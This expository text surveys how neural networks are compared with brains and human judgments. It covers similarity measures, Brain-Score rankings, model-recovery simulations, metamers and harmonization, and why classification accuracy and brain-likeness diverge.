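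The experiment shows that language models capture something that controls activity in the language network, but it doesn't show that the brain learns by predicting the next word or represents the content of a sentence as a language model does. The researchers changed the sentences, not the way the brain processes them. They also predicted the overall strength of the response, which depends heavily on how difficult a sentence is. A model could therefore succeed largely by picking out surprising sentences, much as surprisal alone was enough for some of the voxels that Lepori and colleagues studied.

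## Does a high alignment score show that a network works like the brain?

Surprisal alone can predict activity in parts of the brain's language network as well as thousands of a language model's features do, so a model can predict brain activity well without matching the brain in detail. The same doubt applies to vision scores. A high score is evidence that a network works like the brain only if networks that work differently would score lower, which is often not the case.

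### Rankings depend on the measure

RSA, CKA and linear predictivity agree only partly on how to rank networks, which suggests that they don't all track the same kind of likeness. Ansh Soni and colleagues (2024) compared such measures across many networks and several sets of brain recordings. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives the resulting correlations as 0.73 between linear predictivity and RSA, 0.67 between linear predictivity and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. These are fairly high, but they leave about half of the variation in one measure unexplained by another. According to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), Soni and colleagues found that the inconsistencies undermine some of the field's conclusions. They also found that researchers had often chosen a measure because it was standard or mathematically elegant rather than because it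 suited their question.

The low agreement between RSA and CKA is odd because, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out, the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts the average. Seemingly minor choices in the calculation can therefore change which network looks most like the brain. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that duplicate units are another source of disagreement. If a network has ten copies of one unit, RSA gives that feature ten times the weight, although the copies add no information. Linear predictivity can instead spread one weight over the ten copies. Recordings that sample some kinds of neuron more than others have a similar effect.

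Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared many more tests, most of them from Brain-Score. For 80 networks with scores on all 69 tests, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.198. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from Soni and colleagues, because the 69 tests differ in their data as well as their formulas. Some use recordings from V1 or IT, while others measure whether a network makes the same mistakes as people or relies on shape more than texture. A network could do well on one test and poorly on another without either test being wrong. Still, the low correlation means that no single test can measure how human-like a network is in general.

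Among 42 networks, scores on the odd-one-out task correlated more strongly with V1 scores than with IT scores or scores on other behavioural tests. One would expect the opposite, because the clusters of animate and inanimate objects appear in IT and hardly at all in early visual cortex. The result may be due to chance, since the sample is small.

The way Brain-Score combined its tests also affected the ranking. The overall score was the average of a neural and a behavioural score, and behavioural scores varied much more between networks, so they largely determined the order. The two networks with the best overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural tests. Behavioural scores accounted for 95% of the variance in overall scores, and neural scores for 33% (these shares overlap). The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.92 when Ahlert and colleagues put the scores on a common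 scale before averaging, but at only 0.47 when they instead averaged each network's rank on the individual tests.

One way to choose between measures is to see which track behaviour. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), CKA and a rotation-only mapping were best at separating trained from untrained networks and agreed best with behavioural measures. Linear predictivity agreed with the behavioural measures only moderately. Yamins and Nayebi object that many networks in that comparison had random weights. They expect linear predictivity to do better than RSA and CKA among networks that perform their tasks well, but leave this for others to test.

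Different measures can also agree and still miss the same difference between networks. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a term to the training objective that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike, which turned a smooth spread of units into separate groups of specialists. Both kinds of network recognised about 98.5% of digits. The specialised networks were about as similar to ordinary networks (0.961 by RSA and 0.976 by CKA) as ordinary networks were to one another (0.958 and 0.976). But the specialised networks recognised fewer heavily blurred digits, 28.2% against 31.8%.

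RSA and CKA ignore how a representation spreads information over its units, so it is unsurprising that they didn't detect the change. The blurred digits show that this spread can affect behaviour, at least slightly. There is also no single value above which a score is good. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* reports an experiment that optimised similarity scores directly. High scores didn't guarantee that task information was present in the same form as in the neural data, and what counted as a high score depended on the measure and the dataset.

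### Can a fitted score identify the right network?

With real data, nobody knows which network is most like the brain, so nobody can check whether the analysis has picked the right one. Avitan and Golan avoided this problem with model recovery. They replaced the human participants with a network, ran the usual analysis on its answers, and checked whether the analysis ranked that network first.

They used 20 vision networks with varied designs and training. For each one, they fitted a full linear probe to the human choices on THINGS and set the temperature so that simulated answers would be as variable as people's. They then used each network in turn as the source of synthetic data, sampling answers to a set of triplets from its probabilities. They fitted probes from scratch to these answers for all 20 networks, including the source. The analysis succeeded if the source predicted answers about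 new images better than the other 19 did.

Avitan and Golan repeated this with 30 random sets of images for each source, for a total of 600 simulations per dataset size. They tried 18 sizes, from 50 triplets to 4.2 million. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time. The analysis identified the source in less than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million. Few experiments on human similarity have close to that much data.

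Differences in the number of fitted weights don't explain the errors. Recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan cut every network down to its 500 leading principal components, which made all the probes the same size. It fell to about 70% when they added ten more networks, most of them trained on images and text. Identifying only the source's type of training (with labels, without labels, or with text) should be much easier, but the analysis was right only 73.7% of the time. It correctly identified whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer 70.3% of the time.

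One network can predict another's answers better than the network that produced them, called the source, because the source has to learn its probe again from a limited set of noisy answers. If the source's original similarities were far from human ones, it has a lot to relearn, and a rival that started closer to people needs less data. Consistent with this explanation, the source's lead over a rival tended to be smaller when the first fitting had changed the source's similarities a great deal, and larger when it had changed the rival's. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, whose original similarities were already relatively human-like, often ranked first on data that another network had generated. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second place on average for predicting their own data.

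The third factor was effective dimensionality, which describes how many directions in a representation carry a substantial share of its variation. A common estimate is

D = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. Ten directions with equal variance give a value of 10. If one direction has a variance of 91 and the other nine have a variance of 1 each, D is only about 1.2, even though the representation still has ten dimensions. Sources with a higher effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover, perhaps because the new probe had more directions to get right.

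Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2024) linked higher effective dimensionality to better predictions of visual cortex activity, so some networks may score well because they offer the regression more varied features. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that studies of several brain areas have found no general link. For instance, a simple recurrent network with low dimensionality predicted activity well in the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. They also question whether high dimensionality is a flaw, since brains may need it to support many kinds of behaviour.

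Avitan and Golan tried four levels of flexibility in fitting: no fitting, one weight per feature, a matrix that reduces each representation to ten numbers, and the full matrix. Each increase in flexibility improved the average prediction of human choices, but more flexibility also made it harder to tell which network had produced the data. Fitting moves every network towards the same human similarities, which removes the differences that would tell the networks apart. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human data, and none was significantly better than all the others.

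After probing, the best networks in the 2022 survey had nearly equal scores. This shows that people's similarity judgments are largely recoverable from each of those networks, but the scores are poor evidence about which network is most like people.

The simulations make recovery easier in one way, because the source network was always among the candidates, while no candidate in a real study is a human brain. In a study that Avitan and Golan discuss, Yena Han and colleagues (2023) used noiseless network activations in place of brain data. CKA ranked the correct architecture first when it was available, but didn't separate convolutional networks from transformers well when it was missing. The 80% figure applies only to this set of networks and to odd-one-out choices. Brain recordings provide many continuous measurements for each image, so recovery from them could be better or worse. Avitan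 and Golan recommend choosing images on which the candidates disagree, because most random triplets barely distinguish them.

### Matching a brain as well as another brain does

Some of the visual benchmarks may have little left to measure. To decide when a network has matched a brain closely enough, Feather and colleagues propose comparing it with another brain. They call this the NeuroAI Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. For any chosen measure M, researchers compute two sets of scores:

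brain to brain: M(X_i, X_j) for every pair of individuals i and j

network to brain: M(X_m, X_i) for the network m and every individual i

The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the network isn't systematically further from the brains than the brains are from one another. A complete model of an organism would also have to pass a behavioural test.

The brain-to-brain score is usually lower than the noise ceiling, because both noise and real differences between individuals reduce it. If a network's noise-corrected score is 0.54 and one animal's brain predicts another's with a score of 0.60, the network is only slightly more than halfway to a perfect score but has reached 90% of the brain-to-brain score. Feather and colleagues report figures of about 90% for macaque IT, human fMRI responses to natural images and mouse visual cortex. They conclude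 that the best-known macaque benchmark, which uses rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds, leaves networks little room to improve. Networks still score well below the brain-to-brain score in auditory cortex, the language areas and a frontal area that macaques use to predict how a scene will unfold.

A network may pass because there is too little data to detect a difference, and many macaque datasets come from two animals, which form only one pair. Noisy recordings and small samples of neurons also lower the brain-to-brain score, which makes it easier for a network to reach. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a network's success may show that the dataset is too simple to rule the network out. They also recommend using the strictest measure that suits the question. To find that measure, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal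 transforms*, propose using the strictest set of mappings that can still accurately relate one animal's responses to another's.

Höfling and colleagues applied the test to fMRI recordings of ten people who each watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. They compared 19 visual regions with 47 networks, including classifiers, CLIP, several video networks and one trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. More than half of the networks (26) were versions of ResNet-50 trained on the same indoor scenes for different tasks, and these consistently did worst.

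The video network V-JEPA 2 had the best average score by both RSA and linear predictivity, but very different networks scored nearly as well. Höfling and colleagues treated a network as equivalent to the best one for a region if its average score fell within the 95% confidence interval around the best network's average. Most regions had several equivalent networks. By linear predictivity, the top networks had reached the brain-to-brain score in almost every region, so only RSA still showed a gap.

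Researchers usually compute the brain-to-brain score by comparing people in pairs. They can also compare each person with the average of the other nine, which is less noisy and gives a substantially higher target. Höfling and colleagues think this second comparison may be more meaningful. They also doubt that small differences between networks' scores mean much when all the networks leave most of the variance unexplained.

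### How each region relates to the others

Their own solution is to look at how well a network's layer matches every region, and not only the one it is supposed to model. Human V1, for example, resembles other people's V1 most, V2 somewhat less, and areas further along the ventral stream less again. The list of scores is the region's alignment pattern:

pattern of r = [M(r, region 1), M(r, region 2), …, M(r, region 19)]

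Here r is a region in one person's brain, and the numbered regions are in another person's. Researchers get a pattern for a network layer by putting the layer in place of r. The correlation between the two patterns measures how closely the layer's relations to the rest of the visual system match the region's.

People's patterns were very consistent with one another and differed between regions. For six regions, including V1 and V2, they also resembled a map of the brain's physical connections, based on scans of 1,065 other people. None of the networks reproduced the patterns as well as people's brains did. The networks with the highest ordinary scores often did worse on the patterns than lower-ranked ones, and V-JEPA 2 did particularly badly. Höfling and colleagues then kept only the networks that were equivalent to the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern. This left far fewer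 candidates for most regions, and V-JEPA 2 was seldom among them.

This is good evidence that equal scores can hide large differences, but it is easy to overstate. The main pattern analysis used RSA because linear predictivity had reached its limit, so the networks that failed the analysis had not matched the brain region by region on RSA. V-JEPA 2 did show a suspicious pattern on linear predictivity, where the layer that matched V1 predicted higher areas about as well.

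A correlation between patterns is also a lenient test in one way, because it is unaffected by their overall level and steepness. Suppose V1 in one brain scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 against V1, V4 and a face area in another. A layer that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 has an appropriately low pattern correlation of 0.43 with V1. But a layer that scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 has a correlation of 0.997, even though it scores 0.8 against the face area and V1 scores only 0.3. This leniency makes the networks' failures more striking, but it also means that a network that passed might still be a poor model of V1.

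### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Benchmarks such as Brain-Score test how well a network predicts responses to a fixed collection of images, but not which features of the images produce the predictions. A network could therefore succeed by using features that have little to do with how people see. Psychologists deal with this by changing one property at a time and observing the effect. Bowers and colleagues reviewed such experiments and concluded that networks account for almost none of the findings.

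*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows how the wrong features can produce a high RSA score. Suppose one system responds only to shape and another only to surface texture. When shown two furry dogs and two metal cars, both systems treat the dogs as identical, the cars as identical, and any dog and car as different, so the RSA score is a perfect 1. If a metal dog replaces one of the furry dogs and a furry car replaces one of the metal cars, the first system groups the dogs together and the second groups the furry things together. The score drops to −0.5, even though neither system has changed. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always go together, and so do many other properties.

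The journal published replies from other researchers alongside the article. James DiCarlo and colleagues, who work on Brain-Score, complained that the critics had no better model, and said they were adding new comparisons with people to the platform. Tal Golan, who later carried out the recovery study with Avitan, and other colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. If so, when today's networks fail an experiment, that is a reason to build different ones. This seems right as a defence of using neural networks to model the brain, but a high score still doesn't show that a network works like the brain, because some of the networks that failed the experiments had high scores.

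The dispute continued over the macaque IT recordings. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment with the benchmark's data to find out which visual features drive the predictions. Feather and colleagues describe them as claiming that the predictions depend disproportionately on image backgrounds, and call this a misunderstanding. They reply that cells in IT respond to more than an object's category, and that a good model of IT ought to predict those responses too. This justifies counting backgrounds in an IT score, but a network could still get a good score mostly from backgrounds, and we would then learn little from the score about how IT recognises objects.

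Another way to expose a difference is to look for images that a network can't tell apart. Jenelle Feather, with a different group of colleagues, did this in 2023 for networks that process images and networks that process sounds. They took a natural image x and searched for another input x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x)‖²

where z gives the activations of one layer. The search starts from noise and changes the input a little at a time until the layer responds to it almost exactly as it does to the original. The result is a model metamer, a stimulus that the network treats as the same as the original even though it may look quite different.

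If a network discarded the same information as people do, its metamers would look like the original object to us. Metamers from early layers often did, but many from late layers were completely unrecognisable to people, even though the networks still classified them correctly. Changing how the networks were trained made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less often than the networks did. How recognisable a network's metamers were had little to do with how well it predicted brain activity.

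Brain benchmarks that contain only natural images will miss this kind of failure, because they don't test how a network treats other images. Networks whose metamers other networks could recognise also tended to produce metamers that people could recognise. This suggests that some of what each network ignores is peculiar to that network and not required by its task.

### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

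Yamins and Nayebi think the match between networks and brains is more fundamental than critics believe. They base this on the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024. The principle is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to solve it the same way. The 2026 paper turns this idea into theorems about networks.

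The first theorem gives conditions under which a linear match implies a match between individual units. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that, before this step, one network has units that compute x and y, and another has units that compute x + y and x − y. Weighted sums can turn either pair into the other, so linear predictivity is perfect. After ReLU, the first network's outputs change slope where x or y is zero, and the second network's change slope where x + y or x − y is zero, so no weighted sum of one pair can reproduce the other. Therefore, if two networks match linearly at both this layer and the next, their units must correspond one to one, as long as the next layer uses them.

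According to the second theorem, if two networks have no redundant units and match linearly at the final layer, they almost always have to match at every earlier layer too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for hard enough tasks, the choice of measure matters much less than people suppose, and that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable.

This argument would answer much of the criticism if its conditions held. But Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody knows whether brains, or ordinary trained networks, are free of redundant units in the required sense. The exact theorems assume perfect linear matches. The approximate versions contain constants that nobody has calculated for real networks, and errors can grow at every layer going backward through the network. Fitted scores for real brains are far from perfect, so they fall in the range where the theorems guarantee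 least. The argument is also about two solutions to the same task. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories may be hard, but evolution didn't select visual cortex to do it.

The metamers are also evidence against the strong conclusion, at least for the networks that Feather's group tested. Although those networks had solved a hard task, they had learned to ignore different things than people do.

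### Tools and explanations

A network can be useful for predicting brain activity without working like the brain. Brain-computer interfaces, for example, need accurate predictions of neural activity, as Feather and colleagues point out. Researchers can also use a good predictor as a stand-in for a brain area, to try out interventions or search for images that drive particular neurons. The experiment that used specially chosen sentences to raise and lower activity in the brain's language network shows that this approach can work. For these purposes, the flexible fitting that worried Avitan and Golan is an advantage, and it doesn't matter that several networks would predict equally well.

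Feather and colleagues also defend prediction as a route to explanation. Trained networks have consistently predicted large recordings of brain activity better than easy-to-understand hand-built models, such as the standard account of V1 cells as simple edge filters. Researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a network, which they can't do with a brain, so they may do better to find a network that predicts well and then work out why. Feather and colleagues compare the present stage of research to the period when steam engines were already in use but thermodynamics had not yet been developed.

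The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that the field never settled on what makes a model good, adopted predictive accuracy as a substitute and then overfitted to it. In one case it describes, the most predictive models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit they were meant to explain. Feather and colleagues doubt that there has been much overfitting, because scores have levelled off or even fallen. But a plateau doesn't show that predictive accuracy is the right measure of a good model.

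Höfling and colleagues would hold predictive tools and explanatory models to different standards. A tool only needs a high score on new data. An explanatory model should also reproduce the relations between brain regions and hold up in experiments that manipulate the causes it proposes, and researchers should say in advance which claims their measure can support. V-JEPA 2 would make a good tool for predicting V1, but it has a serious gap as an explanation of V1. The layer that matches V1 predicts the higher areas about as well, and a model of V1 ought to account for how its responses differ from theirs.

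## Why do accuracy and human-like similarity come apart?

Vision networks have become much better at naming what is in a photograph, but not much better at matching human judgments of which photographs are alike. In the 2022 survey, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with zero-shot agreement with human judgments on THINGS. The networks' match to activity in the visual cortex also levels off as accuracy rises.

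### Correct labels leave relations open

A classifier's task doesn't determine which of its categories are most alike. Suppose three networks each have a three-unit final layer with these representations.

| Network | Dog | Cat | Truck | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | None |
| B | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | Truck |
| C | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Cat |

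In network A, the classes are at right angles, so every cosine is 0 and no pair is more similar than any other. With real pictures, the odd one out would depend on noise, and the network would match people's choice about a third of the time. In network B, the cosine is 0.96 for the dog and the cat and 0 for the other pairs, so it picks the truck as the odd one out, as people would. Network C makes the dog and the truck nearly identical.

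All three networks can classify perfectly. In network A, an output unit with weights (1, 0, 0) gives 1 for the dog and 0 for the others. In network B, weights of about (2.86, −2.14, 0) give the same outputs, and similar weights work for network C. The three networks can therefore have identical outputs, so no test of accuracy or confidence could distinguish them.

Training may even favour network A. The weight vector for the dog is about 3.6 times as long in network B as in network A, so random noise in the representation disturbs the output 3.6 times as much. Spreading classes out is the safest way to separate them, and a layer with several hundred units has room for a thousand classes at nearly right angles. A network that did this would classify very well, but its representation would contain almost no information about which classes are related.

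Real networks show much the same pattern on Levels, the dataset of odd-one-out choices that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected for their 2024 study. The dataset has three kinds of triplet. Broad triplets show pictures from three categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. The researchers sampled evenly from 717 groups of ImageNet categories so that ImageNet's many dog breeds and bird species wouldn't dominate. The final dataset has answers from 473 people, with five answers for each triplet.

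Networks A, B and C would all get the right answer on a class-boundary triplet of two dogs and a cat, but only network B would reliably get the broad triplet right. The table shows how often real networks that had not been tuned towards human judgments agreed with the majority of people. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Network | Training | Broad (%) | Fine (%) | Class boundary (%) |
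|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 40.1 | 51.3 | 92.2 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
| SigLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| DINO | Pictures without labels | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| People | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

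ViT-L scored highest on class-boundary triplets but lowest on broad and fine ones, and on broad triplets it was barely better than guessing. Of the three classifiers, the smallest, ViT-S, came closest to people on broad and fine triplets. The two DINO networks, which were not trained to separate labelled categories, did best on both.

People also found the broad triplets hardest, taking a median of 3.3 seconds to answer, compared with 2.0 seconds for triplets at class boundaries. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked whether networks were also uncertain about the triplets that made people hesitate. They measured a network's uncertainty by how close its three similarities were to each other. This uncertainty correlated with people's response times at 0.21 to 0.43 for triplets at class boundaries, but only −0.01 to 0.18 for broad triplets.

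ImageNet classifiers have an advantage at class boundaries because Levels uses ImageNet pictures and these networks were trained on the same categories. The other scores are therefore more informative. Inception v3 scored 82% at class boundaries when trained on ImageNet and 70% when trained on EcoSet, which has 565 categories. But on broad triplets, the ImageNet version scored 36% and the EcoSet version 46%. AlexNet and VGG-16 also did better on broad triplets when trained on EcoSet, though ResNet-50 did slightly worse. Learning to separate a particular set of categories well can evidently leave a network no better, or even worse, at capturing how categories relate to each other.

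The researchers also showed the triplets to two of Google's multimodal language models and asked which of the three pictures was least like the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human majority on 55.0% of broad triplets, 58.8% of fine ones and 89.2% of class-boundary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%, 61.3% and 89.9%, so on broad triplets it agreed with the majority about as often as one person does. Google has since released stronger models. These scores are based on the models' answers, while the others are based on activations, so they shouldn't be ranked together.

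Tuning the same vision networks towards human judgments raised all their scores on broad triplets above 65%, so their weakness on these triplets isn't built into the architecture. Mehta and Bonner found that training on eight broad classes instead of a thousand narrow ones also brought networks closer to people. Both results fit the idea that training on ordinary labels doesn't require networks to learn these broad relations. But this idea doesn't explain what determines the relations they learn instead.

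### Networks give more weight to appearance

One answer is that networks rely more than people do on how things look. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Florian Mahner and colleagues simulated odd-one-out choices from a network's similarities. They then used the same method, similar to SPoSE and VICE, to break down both the network's choices and people's choices into dimensions they could compare directly. Some dimensions were semantic, such as being an animal, and others were visual, such as colour or texture.

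The network had both visual and semantic dimensions, but visual ones dominated, whereas semantic ones dominated in people. Similarities computed from the network's dimensions had a correlation of 0.55 with those computed from the human dimensions. CLIP had a smaller visual bias, which makes sense because it was trained on images paired with captions, and captions tend to describe what things are.

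The researchers also found that people and the network could make the same choice based on different dimensions. Suppose a person gives two objects 2 points of similarity for being the same kind of thing and 1 point for being the same colour, and a network does the opposite. Given a strawberry, a cherry and a grey spanner, both pick the spanner as the odd one out, because the other two are red fruit. But given a strawberry, a lime and a red spanner, the person still picks the spanner, while the network picks the lime because the other two are red. A score based mostly on triplets of the first kind would hide this difference.

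This helps to explain why a network's similarities differ from ours, but not why they don't become more human-like as accuracy rises. The 2026 survey of 162 networks by Mahner and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They divided each network's dimensions into the half that other networks shared most and the half that they shared least. The more widely shared half matched 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The less shared dimensions also reflected simpler visual properties. More accurate networks don't seem to have fewer of these dimensions, since accuracy had no reliable effect on how widely a network's dimensions were shared. Training a network to classify objects gives no reason to remove them, because colour and texture are often good clues to an object's category.

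### Accurate networks use different parts of the picture

Networks can differ from us in which parts of a picture they use, as well as in which properties of an object they rely on. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) argued that the difference in which parts they use is growing. They began with three Brain-Score datasets of inferotemporal (IT) activity, where the best predictions got worse as networks became more accurate.

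The researchers then used recordings that show which parts of a picture drive a neuron. Two monkeys looked at a fixed dot while the same photographs appeared in many positions, so that each part of a photograph in turn fell on the small region of the visual field to which the neurons respond. This produced a map of each neuron's activity across each photograph. They cut the photographs into matching patches and measured the linear predictivity of 135 networks.

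The best fits again fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. This was also true of transformers, self-supervised networks, networks trained on extra data, and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. The maps suggested that this was because the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually go with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded strongly to the background.

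*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on Brain-Score, predictions of IT activity improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At that peak, networks explained about half of the neural variance. The activity maps showed a similar reversal across several hundred networks. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture, and another four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT activity only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

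The third comparison used people instead of monkeys. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a picture that are most useful for recognising the object. To make comparable maps for networks, the researchers calculated how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's decision. The best match was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on background textures or watermarks.

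### Harmonization

If networks use the wrong parts of the picture, training them to use the right ones should help. The method that Linsley and colleagues used for this, harmonization, adds the human maps to the training objective:

L = L_labels + λ Σ ‖M_k(network) − M_k(human)‖

L_labels measures classification errors. M_k is a map of which pixels matter, blurred to level k. Summing over several levels of blur rewards a network for relying on roughly the right area, even if the details differ. The constant λ sets how much the maps count. The full version also penalizes large weights. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way, with human maps for 200,000 ImageNet pictures. When a picture had no map, only the classification errors counted.

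On average, the harmonized networks predicted IT activity significantly better than the best ordinary network in each of the three sets of recordings. They had learned from people's behaviour, not from brain data, so the improvement can't come from fitting the recordings directly. This is good evidence that the choice of features matters and that an unsuitable architecture isn't the main obstacle. However, the activity maps are a narrow test, because each monkey saw only 14 photographs and the neurons were in face-selective patches of cortex. Training a network to rely less on the background might help more in those patches than in the rest of IT.

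### Decline or plateau?

Other researchers find that as networks become more accurate, their match to the brain levels off but doesn't get worse. In Gokce and colleagues' study of eight brain datasets, networks that classified better also had higher average neural scores, whether they had learned from ImageNet or EcoSet, though the gains shrank among the most accurate networks. The range of accuracies tested doesn't explain the disagreement, since one of their transformers reached 78% on ImageNet, well past the supposed turning point of 70%.

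Part of the explanation may be that the trend lines on Brain-Score follow only the best network at each level of accuracy. That best score depends on how many networks people have tried at that level and what they were trying to do. The network at the turning point, VOneGRCNN, came from a project to improve predictions of visual cortex, whereas engineers who build the most accurate networks usually aren't trying to match the brain. If nobody has yet tried to build a brain-like network with 90% accuracy, the best scores will fall even if higher accuracy doesn't itself make networks less brain-like. The controlled studies by Gokce and colleagues avoid this problem by using standard designs, but that also means they can't show what happens when engineers change everything they can to gain a few more points of accuracy.

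The number of photographs may matter too. A regression fitted to thousands of varied photographs can learn to ignore background features that don't help predict a neuron, but with only 14 it has much less chance to do so, and a network that emphasises backgrounds will score lower. This could explain why scores decline on the activity maps but plateau in larger datasets, though not why they decline on Brain-Score.

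A different kind of measure supports a real decline. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares, image by image, the decisions a simple classifier reads out of a network with those it reads out of a monkey's V4 and IT neurons. Among 43 ImageNet networks, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and more accurate networks had lower values (a correlation of −0.70 with accuracy). This trend covers all the networks, so it can't come from following only the top scores. But the networks were again ready-made, so they differed in many ways besides accuracy.

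However, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* reports that networks that generalise better match human brain activity more closely. It links both properties to neighbouring representations that vary in fewer independent directions.

The plateau is therefore well established, but the decline depends on the measure and on which networks are sampled. Either is enough to show that accuracy is no longer a useful guide to how brain-like a network is.

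### The same decisions from different representations

The toy networks A, B and C gave identical outputs from different representations. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues showed that the same can be true of trained networks, and that the difference in representation can affect a Brain-Score result as much as a change of architecture does.

A large network has many directions in which its weights can change with almost no effect on its outputs. The researchers start from a trained network and take a small step in one of these directions. They then correct any drift by minimising

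½ × average of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀(x) is the original network's output for image x and f(x) is the current one. Repeating the two steps many times can take the network a long way from where it started. The researchers can also steer, by choosing those harmless steps that raise or lower some other quantity.

Researchers started with the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, and steered it towards better or worse predictions of macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex activity in the MajajHong2015 recordings. They used a simplified score based on ridge regression during the search and the official Brain-Score measure for the final networks. The final scores ranged from 0.618 when steered down to 0.719 when steered up. This range of about 0.10 was wider than the 0.074 spanned by seven different architectures tested in the same way.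 Yet the steered networks made the same decision as the original on at least 94% of images.

Some of that range comes from fitting the particular recordings used for steering. On images and recording sites not used for steering, the range shrank to 0.039, about half of the gap between architectures. The score of a smaller transformer, ViT-S, moved from 0.546 to 0.627 on images left out of the steering, which is slightly more than the gap. Steering changed predictions for IT but hardly changed those for V1, V2 and V4. Even by the strictest test, a good part of the apparent difference between architectures could come from where training happened to stop.

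This freedom also affects how closely networks resemble one another. Huang and colleagues steered ViT-S's representations towards those of the larger ViT-B. The average similarity between the two, measured by CKA, rose from 0.78 to 0.96, while ViT-S made the same decision as before on 96% of the images used to hold its outputs steady. On new ImageNet pictures, it made the same decision about nine times in ten, and its accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point. The task alone therefore doesn't determine how closely separately trained networks resemble each other.

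This experiment shows most directly that behaviour doesn't determine representation, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces the representations it does. Researchers had to search deliberately for these networks, and training without steering seems to reach a much narrower range of solutions. They also didn't steer the networks towards human similarity judgments. The toy case suggests that they could, since the classes can be rearranged without changing any decisions.

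### Agreement on mistakes

Some measures of human likeness have risen with accuracy, while others have not. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) plotted networks' ImageNet accuracy against several of their Brain-Score results. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with agreement with human recognition behaviour. Its relation with how well the networks predicted IT activity was weaker but still positive overall, although the most accurate networks predicted IT less well. Accuracy had no positive relation with predictions of V1 or V2 activity.

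A common measure of whether a network fails on the same pictures as people do is error consistency. If a person gets a proportion p of the pictures right and a network gets q right, they will agree by chance on

c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of them, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

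κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the agreement actually observed. Suppose a person gets 80 pictures out of 100 right and a network gets 90 right, and that six of the network's ten mistakes are on pictures the person also gets wrong. They agree on 82 pictures, but chance alone would give 74. The error consistency is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31.

The correction matters because accurate observers agree most of the time. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated.

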